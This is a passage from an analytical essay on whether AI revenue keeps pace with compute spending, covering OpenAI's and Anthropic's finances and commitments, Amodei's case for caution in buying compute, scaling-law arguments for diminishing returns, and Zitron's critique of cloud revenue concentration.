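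Three data points also can't separate cause from effect. Friar describes a flywheel in which compute leads to better models, better models attract more customers, and the added revenue pays for more compute. She also says that OpenAI commits capital in stages, in response to signs of demand. So revenue growth causes compute growth as well as the reverse. If a company rented compute in proportion to its sales, the elasticity would be one even if the last gigawatt had brought in no customers.

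Some of the compute also goes into research. If half of it did in 2025, the half that served customers was bringing in about $21 billion per gigawatt, and a change in the split would alter revenue per gigawatt even if customers paid the same. Gigawatts also measure electricity, and newer chips do more computing with each watt. If computing per watt doubled between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew 19-fold and the elasticity was about 0.78. Altman's equation is about computing power, though a lender may care more about money spent.

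Friar firmly believes that more compute in those years would have brought faster adoption and more revenue. OpenAI made this argument to investors in an April 2026 memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", as taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI put Anthropic's 2025 capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in the memo and said Anthropic had been cautious about buying more because it misjudged demand.

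Anthropic's figures, though, show that revenue can follow compute only loosely. At the end of 2025, its annualised revenue was $9 billion, or about $6.4 billion per gigawatt, much less than OpenAI's. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the company's data centres, puts its 2026 capacity at 5 gigawatts. You and Bye cite a report that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $65 billion by the end of July. Even if it already had all 5 gigawatts by then, that is $13 billion per gigawatt and an elasticity of about 1.55.

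This is the best evidence that the exponent can exceed one, at least for a single company over seven months. Part of the growth was business taken from a rival. Quartz reports that Anthropic's share of American businesses' spending on AI rose to 40% while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. A company that takes customers from a competitor can have an elasticity well above one even if the industry's overall elasticity is lower.

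OpenAI's later figures are less encouraging. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts its annualised revenue at roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target. The article cites a Wall Street Journal report that partly blames the new model's poor reception. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) adds that revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, and that insiders blame the stall on customers not increasing their spending. Two months is a short time, but a shortage of compute doesn't seem to explain the stall. In April OpenAI expected to have a low double-digit number of gigawatts within a year. At Friar's ratio, even 10 gigawatts would require $100 billion of annualised revenue,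 twice the November figure.

OpenAI seems to be counting on roughly constant returns, not accelerating ones, as its computing capacity grows fifteenfold. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company expected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, and according to the April memo, it would have 30 gigawatts of capacity by then. Together, these figures imply a little over $9 billion per gigawatt and an elasticity of about 0.96 from 2025 onwards, though they come from different documents and may not belong to a single plan.

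### Two exponentials and who gets paid for them

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, bases the case on demand for computing. In a September 2025 interview, available as The Singju Post's *The Future of AI Computing* (2025), he said OpenAI was going through "two exponentials". The number of customers is growing exponentially, and so is the computation per use, because models now reason at length before they answer. Total demand for compute is the product of the two.

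Multiplying two exponentials gives another exponential with a growth rate roughly equal to the sum of theirs. If users and computation per use both double every year, demand quadruples every year. So Huang's argument supports very fast growth but not double exponential growth, unless the growth rate of one of his two factors is also rising.

In his March keynote, Jensen Huang estimated that computation per task had risen about 10,000-fold in two years and usage about 100-fold, for a millionfold rise in demand (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026). In a May conversation, he multiplied 1,000 by 100 instead, which gives a 100,000-fold rise (Milken Institute, 2026). He called the millionfold figure "the feeling that we all have", and it is probably best taken as an impression. OpenAI's compute grew 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better chips and software can account for some of the difference, but much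 of the demand he describes must be for computing that nobody supplied, or that customers wanted only at a very low price.

The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose only a little more than twelvefold over 2024 and 2025. If demand really grew a millionfold in about the same time, revenue per unit of demand fell by a factor of roughly 80,000.

Whether extra computation brings in extra money depends on how the developer charges for it. A customer on a flat $20 monthly plan brings in $20 whether each answer takes one unit of compute or ten, so longer reasoning raises the developer's costs without raising revenue unless it attracts or keeps subscribers. Customers who pay by use bring in more money when they use more compute. OpenAI sells both ways. Nvidia gets paid for its chips in either case, so Huang is right that, for Nvidia, watts are "basically revenues".

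Developers also bid against each other for compute. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation with the chip analyst Dylan Patel about how the two companies can outbid everyone else because they earn more from compute. Their bidding could push its price up towards what it earns them, and most of the profit would then go to the owners and makers of the chips. Huang said in May that four- and five-year-old chips were rising in price, which helps lenders who hold such chips as collateral but hurts developers who rent them.

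Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Its spending on compute reached nearly $10 billion in the same quarter, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You). Fourfold annual growth in compute spending is much slower than twelvefold growth in revenue. But *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute costs rose to 58% of revenue in that quarter, so they had begun to grow faster than revenue. Some of that compute may pay off later, through models still in training.

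Huang's long-run argument rests on the size of the market. He estimates that human intelligence accounts for about $50 trillion of the world's yearly output. He argues that an employer who pays someone $100,000 would gladly add $10,000 of AI if it made that person two or three times as productive. He scales this up to $10 trillion of AI a year worldwide, which would leave $5 trillion a year for infrastructure at a 50% gross margin. But $10 trillion is 20% of the $50 trillion, twice the 10% of pay in his example. At 10%, the infrastructure budget would be $2.5 trillion a year. That is still very large, but it depends on nearly every employer seeing gains of the size he assumes, and on competition not driving the price of AI far below what it is worth to them.

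The investor Brad Gerstner, interviewing Huang, asked whether AI revenue could grow from about $100 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2030. Huang answered that the industry had already reached that level, because the large internet companies now run their existing businesses on AI. That helps explain who buys Nvidia's chips, but revenue those companies would have earned anyway doesn't help repay a new loan. Gerstner's estimate for 2026 has turned out too low even if only new revenue is counted. OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed $100 billion of annualised revenue by August, and You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year.

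### From gigawatts to finished work

Friar updated OpenAI's argument in July 2026 in *Building abundant intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026), which keeps the flywheel but doesn't extend her series of gigawatts and revenue. She now writes that the objective "is not to build the most infrastructure", and proposes measuring the cost of a successful outcome, including time, retries, oversight and errors. That measure suits the threshold argument better than price per token does, because the customer in the example of the 100-step job cares about the $45 saving and would pay more per token for a model that finishes.

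The essay also describes gains that need no new chips. OpenAI used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to improve the software that serves its models, which cut serving costs by 20%. On ARC-AGI-3, a test for AI agents, changes to how the system retained its reasoning and managed context raised the same model's score from 13.3% to 38.3% while using a sixth of the output tokens. As Friar argues, such savings let the same infrastructure support more work. But they also weaken the link between compute and value, since a company can sometimes get a large gain in capability without buying any compute. Whether it then needs more chips or fewer depends on how much extra work customers bring.

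The day before the essay appeared, OpenAI cut the prices of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. To earn as much revenue from each model as before, it would need customers to use Luna five times as much and Terra 1.25 times as much. If the 20% saving in serving costs were the only one, Luna's new price would cover the cost of serving it only if that cost had been no more than a quarter of the old price. It may well have been, and there may be other savings, but the essay doesn't give the margins.

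Friar offers evidence that use is growing. OpenAI's models reach more than one billion active users and two million businesses, and six months after signing up, people send roughly 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work. She also acknowledges a problem that would remain however fast value rose with compute. Companies have to plan AI infrastructure years before they need it, while models, products and customer demand change much faster.

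## The case that growth is real but its timing can bankrupt a borrower

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to bring in trillions of dollars a year before 2030, but he won't buy as much compute as that forecast seems to justify. He explained why to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. A developer has to reserve data centres one or two years before it can use them, so it commits to paying for them before it knows what its revenue will be. If the revenue comes a year late, the developer can go bankrupt even though it was right about the technology.

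Amodei puts the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and his hunch is that it will take one to three years. He is less sure how soon anyone will pay for it. Revenue in the trillions might follow a year or two later, or it might take as long as five years, though he doubts that. Large companies have to put new software through legal and security checks before thousands of employees can use it. Even a company with a cure for a disease has to test it, win approval and manufacture it before earning anything from it.

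### An order for a trillion dollars a year

Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold a year. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company that trusted this trend could order $1 trillion of compute a year from that date, or $5 trillion over five years. The table compares that order with a smaller one of $300 billion a year, a figure Amodei also mentions.

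| Growth from $10 billion | Revenue at end of 2027 | Yearly shortfall on $1 trillion of compute | Yearly shortfall on $300 billion of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $1 trillion | None | None |
| Nearly ninefold each year | $800 billion | $200 billion | None |
| Fivefold each year | $250 billion | $750 billion | $50 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion | $200 billion |

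Fivefold growth is 400% a year, far more than any lender charges. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) gives a realistic rate for this kind of borrowing. At 9%, the interest on $1 trillion is $90 billion a year. The company's shortfall is more than eight times that with fivefold growth and ten times that after a year's delay, so even an interest-free loan wouldn't save it in either case. It could try to borrow until its revenue caught up, but after a year's delay it would be asking for $900 billion with $100 billion of revenue, and a lender couldn't tell whether the growth was late or would never come.

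The danger increases with the growth rate. If a company orders compute to match revenue that grows by a factor g each year, and the revenue arrives L years late, it covers only this share of the bill:

share covered = 1 / g^L

If revenue grows 40% a year but arrives a year later than planned, a company can still pay 71% of its compute bill. If revenue grows tenfold a year, the company can pay 10% after a one-year delay and 32% after a six-month delay. Amodei says that "no hedge on earth" could save a company that had bought $1 trillion of compute and earned $800 billion. At tenfold growth, a delay of about five weeks would cause that shortfall. If growth were double exponential, the growth rate would keep rising, and for a company that ordered compute to match, the longest delay it could survive would keep shrinking.

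The example is harsh partly because the company plans to spend all its revenue on compute. Amodei describes profit margins as the buffer between buying too much and buying too little. A company that wanted $1.50 of revenue for each dollar of compute would order $667 billion of compute if it expected $1 trillion of revenue. It could still pay for the compute if revenue came in at $800 billion, but not at $250 billion.

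He concludes that a company in this position can support hundreds of billions of dollars of compute, not trillions, and must accept that it may turn customers away. But even $300 billion a year isn't safe if revenue comes a year late. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it thinks are possible.

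### Profit as a forecasting error

Amodei uses two simplified examples to explain why an AI company's profit is a poor guide to whether the business is sound. In one, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half goes to inference, which supports $150 billion of revenue, and half goes to training and research. The company earns a profit of $50 billion.

The company chooses its total compute in advance. Demand then determines how much of it serves customers, and the rest goes to research. The outcomes below all assume $3 of revenue for each dollar of inference compute.

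| Revenue from customers | Compute for inference | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $240 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion | $140 billion |

So a company that overestimates demand makes a loss and has plenty of compute for research, while one that underestimates it makes a large profit but has little compute left for research. A company breaks even when the share of its compute used for research equals its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the compute that serves customers. Here the gross margin is 67%, so a company that uses 50% of its compute for research makes a profit.

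Patel asked why the share of compute used for research should stay near half if AI progress is so valuable. Amodei answered that returns to research compute are logarithmic. Raising the share from 50% to 70% costs another $20 billion and makes the training run 1.4 times as large, which adds only about 15% of what a tenfold increase would add. The same $20 billion spent on inference would support $60 billion of revenue if there were enough customers. He therefore thinks companies will use a substantial fraction of their compute for research, but nowhere near all of it.

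Epoch AI's formula supports this. If output scales with training compute to the power c, the best share of compute for training is c / (1 + c). If c is 1, the best share is half, and raising it to 70% would cut output by 16%. If c were 2, the best share would be two thirds, and research would use up the whole gross margin in Amodei's account. So if training compute is valuable enough, Patel is right to suspect that a believer in fast progress should make no profit.

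Amodei's other account calculates profit for each model separately. A company spends $1 billion to train a model, which the next year brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. The model has made a profit of $2 billion. That same year, the company spends $10 billion training its successor, so the company loses $7 billion. If every successor costs ten times as much as the model before it and earns in proportion, each model is profitable, but the company's losses grow tenfold a year.

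With these numbers, the company breaks even if each model costs three times as much as the one before. Amodei thinks the industry's compute is growing about that fast. At tenfold growth, the newest model always costs more than all the earlier ones combined. If the third model costs $100 billion and earns a quarter of what the pattern predicts, it loses $25 billion, which is more than the $22 billion profit from the first two.

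Amodei expects the losses to end when training costs level off, which he thinks must eventually happen in a finite economy. Patel objected that a developer can't call its models profitable while treating the next one as optional, because without a new model its margins would last about two months. Amodei agreed that training the next model is part of the business, but he expects only three or four large developers to survive, as in cloud computing, because entering the market is so expensive. He cites the Cournot model, in which a few firms each decide how much to produce and competition doesn't push the price down to cost. With three identical firms and a straight-line demand curve, the price exceeds cost by a quarter of the gap between cost and the most any customer would pay. That would leave a profit, as long as newcomers stay out and customers don't see the models as interchangeable.

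### Patel's objection

Patel found it hard to reconcile Amodei's caution with his forecasts. He argued that a system that can do everything a Nobel laureate can do would serve a market worth trillions of dollars, so he would "happily buy $5 trillion worth of compute" to run a country of them. If banks and drug companies were slow to use these systems, the systems could start their own companies or develop better AI, work that needs no outside customers.

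Amodei replied that nobody could produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027, and that a company that ordered it would go bankrupt if the geniuses arrived in mid-2028. He also doubted that $1 trillion of compute a year would be much more useful than $300 billion. Patel said the difference would matter if a competitor had $1 trillion. Amodei granted some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

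He added that the industry as a whole is already building roughly what Patel wants. He estimates that it will build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that this amount will roughly triple each year, reaching some 300 gigawatts in 2029. He puts the cost of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so the compute built in 2029 alone would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. At that cost per gigawatt, OpenAI's revenue of about $10 billion per gigawatt would at best just cover its compute.

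In many respects the reply applies best to a company that pays for compute out of AI revenue. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, lists capital spending plans for 2026 of $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and up to $135 billion at Meta. These companies have other large businesses and could survive a delay that would ruin Anthropic. Patel's point about AI research is harder to dismiss, since better models might be worth far more than the rent on the chips. But the rent is due every month, and research brings in no money until someone buys the resulting model.

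Patel also suggested that Amodei's caution would suit someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei disagreed. In the slowest case he finds plausible, the geniuses arrive in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions by 2030.

### Anthropic's record since the interview

Demand soon exceeded Amodei's forecast, an error he had worried about less than a shortfall. Anthropic (2026) announced that its annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Daily Tribune's *Anthropic chases more computing muscle* (2026) reports that the company had expected to grow about tenfold during the year but was on pace to grow eightyfold.

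Anthropic didn't have enough compute for this, and most of the capacity in its earlier deals was not due until late 2026 or early 2027 (VentureBeat). So it rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre built by its rival xAI, which gave it 300 megawatts within a month (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and a second site, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. If demand collapsed, Anthropic could leave for about $3.75 billion instead of paying roughly $44 billion over the full term, an option that Amodei's trillion-dollar example doesn't include.

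The quarterly results come from Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase on previous quarter | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | −$0.6 billion |

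The second quarter fits Amodei's first account well. Anthropic's compute cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, but only 55% of revenue a year later. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) attributes the drop to revenue growing faster than the capacity the company had committed to in advance. Anthropic had underestimated demand and so made a profit two years earlier than it had told investors to expect.

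The account leaves out that a company short of compute can buy more at short notice, at a higher price. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of such compute, about half its compute bill, and named this as a main reason for its operating loss. The other main reason was $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Underestimating demand was therefore expensive, but it didn't threaten the company's survival.

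Growth then slowed sharply, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If sustained for a year, the second-quarter rate would multiply revenue about 35-fold. The third-quarter rate would multiply it about 4.6-fold, slightly less than the fivefold growth that bankrupts the company in Amodei's example. Preliminary figures also show that revenue grew by fewer dollars in the third quarter than in the second (Blodget, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*), whereas in exponential growth the dollar increase would have risen.

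If Anthropic had ordered $1 trillion of compute a year from the end of 2027, it would now be in serious trouble. Its annualised revenue would reach only about $460 billion by then if it grew 47% a quarter, and $176 billion if it grew by $5.4 billion a quarter. Amodei was right not to extrapolate from tenfold growth, even though revenue may still grow close to tenfold in 2026. The Chinese news report *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好* (赵) cites an estimate of about $89 billion in annualised revenue at the end of the year.

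### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has also become a much bigger buyer of computing. In February 2026 it expected to pay its three main cloud providers at least $80 billion through 2029 to run Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029*. By early November its purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, came to $895.4 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

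However, the payments are spread over about 19 years. A later amendment to the filing raised the total slightly, to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from October 2026, $451.6 billion in all by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The payments are largest from late 2027 to 2030, averaging about $117 billion a year. They then fall to about $30 billion a year, unless Anthropic signs more contracts, which it surely will if it keeps growing.

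The first year's commitments of $70.7 billion are slightly more than the $68 billion Anthropic would take in if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level. If revenue instead keeps growing by $5.4 billion a quarter, it will total about $122 billion over those twelve months, and the commitments will take 58% of it, the same share that compute took in the third quarter. So Anthropic needs revenue growth to meet its bills in the coming year, though the growth doesn't have to be exponential.

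Some of the contracts offer protection against delays. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion carries termination rights or depends on conditions such as a partner obtaining finance, according to the Chinese report *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. Paying on delivery helps if a data centre opens late, but not if customers come late.

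Anthropic's customers have committed to far less. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), and in June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Its main cushion is the $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit it had at the end of September. If revenue stopped growing, other costs stayed at their third-quarter level excluding the donation charges, and Anthropic neither raised more money nor cancelled any contracts, that money would run out in 2029.

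## The case that returns will flatten before the debts are paid

Amodei worries that revenue will arrive late. Other people doubt it will ever grow enough to repay what the industry has borrowed. Some of them argue that each gain in capability takes far more compute than the last. Others argue that the income behind the debt comes from a few customers who can't afford to keep paying.

### A million times the compute

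The technical argument starts from scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from the compute, data and size used to train it. Error here means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In the law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, loss L falls as a small power of compute C:

L ∝ C^−0.05

To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply compute by

2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1,050,000

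Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, points out that in OpenAI's graph, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold. The line looks encouraging because both axes are logarithmic. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Ord said the industry has already halved the loss once. Halving it again would take another millionfold increase in compute, and he doubts that anyone could afford the halving after that.

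Ord agrees that progress has been fast, but he objects that steady gains have come from exponentially rising inputs, which can't keep rising that way forever. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as the one before. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, but he argues that they don't improve the exponent relating compute to performance.

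The factor of a million also depends on what counts as error. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reduce the loss to zero. A later scaling law, Chinchilla, separates this unavoidable loss from the part training can remove. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that halving the removable part takes about 90 times the compute, which implies an exponent of about 0.15. In Ord's figures, compute and algorithms together improve about twelvefold a year. At that pace, a 90-fold increase takes less than two years, and a millionfold increase takes five and a half. Fogelson and colleagues also cite evidence that many new algorithms help large models more than small ones, which would raise the exponent.

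Ord accepts that income may rise much faster than technical measures do. He writes that if income rose more than proportionally to compute, we would expect a few companies to each invest as much as they could. That is roughly what has happened, though companies would also do this if they were all making the same mistake.

### Reinforcement learning gets expensive

Since late 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the approaches that led to correct ones. Models trained this way can benefit from reasoning at length before they answer, which takes more inference compute.

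*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) estimates how much compute these gains require. On AIME, a mathematics test for strong high-school students, 100 times the inference compute typically raises a model's score from about 20% to 80%. Reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times the compute for the same gain, which is the square of that increase. To compare both with pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, Ord uses earlier estimates that 100 times more pre-training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. Matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training, about one GPT generation, would therefore take a million times more compute for reinforcement learning.

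At first, developers could scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute because it was such a small part of training. It grew about tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, and by Ord's estimate this raised the total compute for training by only about 10%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and the one after that by about nine. A chart from xAI suggested that reinforcement learning had already matched pre-training in its Grok 4 model by July 2025.

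A developer can't spread the cost of inference over more users. If a model needs 30 times as much reasoning to reach its best results, each answer costs the developer about 30 times as much.

Ord's ratios are rough because he read them off published charts, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the most important one. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, and says the field still can't predict the returns to reinforcement learning as well as it can predict the returns to pre-training. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility of thresholds, where a $100,000 query can solve a research problem that a $100 query can't. Someone may gladly pay for such a query.

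Ord forecasts a milder slowdown than his arithmetic might suggest. He expected progress to slow slightly in 2026 and appreciably from 2027, because he thought reinforcement learning had room for about two more tenfold increases in compute. He expects added compute to contribute about half as much to progress as it has since 2020. He also allows that a new method could take over when the present ones stop producing gains, much as Kurzweil's S-curves follow one another. The loss of OpenAI's base models has so far fallen much faster in 2026 than in the years before, contrary to Ord's view that the gains from pre-training were running out.

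### Tests with a maximum score

Another argument for shrinking returns compares test scores with compute. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) plots the two for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and concludes that ten times the compute adds only one or two percentage points.

This fit is weak evidence. Shukla chose an S-shaped curve that levels off near 95% and anchored it to two models, so the curve would have flattened whatever the other models scored. In the paper, the return per tenfold increase in compute is about 12 points at the larger anchor model's compute, 3 points at ten times that compute, and less than 1 point beyond a hundred times. The headline figure of one or two points therefore applies only at compute well beyond that model's. Shukla also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the Chinchilla law that is the exponent for model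 size.

Even a curve that fit the test scores perfectly would show little about usefulness, because scores on a test with a maximum of 100% have to flatten as models approach it. A rise from 90% to 95% is only five points, but it halves the number of mistakes.

Fogelson and colleagues explain how the choice of measure can decide whether returns seem to shrink. Take again a job that a single mistake ruins, and let ε be the small probability that the model gets a step wrong. The longest job that it completes with probability q then has about

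n = −ln(q) / ε

steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of the job. The table starts with a model that gets 99% of steps right and assumes that every 90-fold increase in compute halves its error rate.

| Compute | Steps the model gets right | Gain | Longest job it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | | 69 steps |
| 90 | 99.5% | 0.5 points | 138 steps |
| 8,100 | 99.75% | 0.25 points | 277 steps |
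| 729,000 | 99.875% | 0.125 points | 554 steps |

A programmer who checks the model's work every few steps will soon notice little difference between models, but one who wants to hand over a whole project will still notice the differences.

Fogelson and colleagues mainly ask whether cheaper models catch up. If customers care about a measure that has a maximum, a developer with a fixed budget eventually gets close to the leader, because better chips and algorithms help both. In chess, a cheap phone can already beat the world champion. If the measure has no maximum, the leader's advantage usually lasts. Open models have often matched the leading ones within a year, while a loan for chips may run for five, so a developer could lose its advantage long before it repays the loan.

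But a measure can grow without limit and still grow too slowly for revenue to cover the cost of compute. In the table, the elasticity of job length with respect to compute is about 0.15. If customers paid in proportion to job length, as they might when replacing hours of human work, ten times the compute would raise revenue by only about 40%. For revenue to grow as fast as compute, a job twice as long would have to be worth 90 times as much.

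The table's 90-fold increase is clearly too pessimistic as a description of recent years. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the length of software tasks that AI agents complete 80% of the time has doubled about every seven months. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, or 2.6-fold in seven months. If compute accounted for all of the progress, the elasticity of task length with respect to compute would be about 0.74, and revenue would keep pace with compute if doubling the length of a task made it worth 2.6 times as much. Better algorithms account for some of the progress, so the true elasticity is lower.

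Ord finds the match between OpenAI's revenue and its compute suspiciously close. Revenue depends on prices, competitors and the supply of new customers as well as on intelligence, so he sees no reason for the exponent relating revenue to compute to stay so close to one. He suspects that revenue mostly drove compute, rather than the reverse.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that the economic returns from additional compute "may diminish". They note that scaling laws predict technical measures, not a model's value to its users. They cite GPT-4.5, which improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted but which OpenAI discontinued. They also warn that disappointing revenue could slow the technology, because companies would cut their spending and training compute would stop growing fivefold a year.

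GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tests even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. This is good news for people who worry that progress will stop, but less so for lenders who hold chips as collateral. Bengio and colleagues regard four paths to 2030 as plausible, ranging from no further progress to rapid acceleration.

### Who pays for the data centres

Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, argues that the big cloud companies spend far more on AI than they earn from it, and that most of what they earn comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. In his view, those two can pay only because investors, including the cloud companies themselves, keep giving them money.

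OpenAI provided about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June 2026, according to Zitron's *Concentration Risk*. Corden (2026) reports the same share in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. Microsoft's annual filing lists $24.1 billion of revenue from its agreements with OpenAI, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*. Zitron, citing Bloomberg, puts Microsoft's total AI revenue at $33.3 billion, which makes OpenAI's share 72%.

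Microsoft's finance chief has said that 90% of cloud spending comes from outside the two leading AI developers. That can be true even though OpenAI provides most of Microsoft's AI revenue, because cloud revenue also includes office software and part of LinkedIn. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* reports cloud revenue of $214.4 billion. OpenAI's $24.1 billion is 11% of that and 7% of Microsoft's total revenue of $331 billion, so Microsoft would probably survive if OpenAI failed.

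The figures for the other cloud companies are less certain. Zitron's *The AI Demand Bubble* cites a Barclays estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic account for 73% of Amazon's AI revenue in 2026, and a UBS estimate of 59%. UBS also expects the two to provide 28% of all Google Cloud revenue in 2026 and nearly half in 2027.

Zitron makes the gap between AI revenue and spending look much larger than it is, because he compares a year's revenue with a year's capital spending on equipment that will work for years. He puts Microsoft's spending at $115.9 billion, but Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* gives more than $145 billion, which makes the gap wider. In the last quarter, about two thirds of the spending went on short-lived equipment such as chips. If that held all year, and Microsoft repaid the equipment over five years and the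 buildings over thirty, the payments at 7% would come to about $27 billion a year. Microsoft's cloud revenue rose by $45.5 billion that year. This doesn't prove that the spending paid off, because some of the increase had nothing to do with AI and the payments leave out running costs. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, grew even faster in the following quarter, by 48%.

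Zitron's argument about cash is better supported. *The Hater's Guide To AI Debt (Part 1)* (Zitron, 2026) cites reports that Oracle, Google and Amazon are now spending more cash than they bring in. Microsoft still had $19.6 billion of free cash flow in the quarter to June, though that was 23% less than a year earlier.

### Suppliers that fund their customers

A cloud company can buy shares in an AI developer, which then spends the money renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports the rent as revenue and investors see growing demand, though some of the money came from the cloud company itself.

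This matters more for some companies than others. According to CentrumXP, Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it promised OpenAI. It received twice that amount from OpenAI in the last financial year alone, so most of that revenue must have come from somewhere other than Microsoft's investment. Zitron's case is stronger for Amazon, which has put $50 billion into OpenAI. Barclays expects OpenAI to spend $44 billion with Amazon from 2026 to 2028, so Amazon's investment could cover all of that spending.

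Zitron (2026), in *Dead Money*, goes further, claiming that the two developers received more than $217 billion in nine months, the vast majority of it from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. This is hard to reconcile with his article from the month before, in which he put the three cloud companies' total investment at $77 billion, because Nvidia would have had to provide most of the rest.

Funding a customer can make sense because the supplier gets shares in return. Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI was worth $135 billion at the valuation in its filing. But if OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose the value of those shares and the rent OpenAI pays it at the same time.

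Zitron thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar problem with their own customers. Among businesses that use the payments company Ramp, 1% of customers account for 80% of spending on the two developers, and many of these are technology companies and AI start-ups. The start-ups often sell AI for less than they pay for it and cover the difference with venture capital. Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, raised over $800 million in 2025 and ended the year with about $190 million of annualised revenue. If investors became less willing to fund AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic could lose these customers when they also needed to raise money.

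However, Zitron treats the Ramp figure as a share of the two developers' entire business revenue, even though Ramp's data leave out very large customers such as Microsoft and the major banks. He also doesn't know how much of the top 1% depends on venture capital.

### Zitron's record

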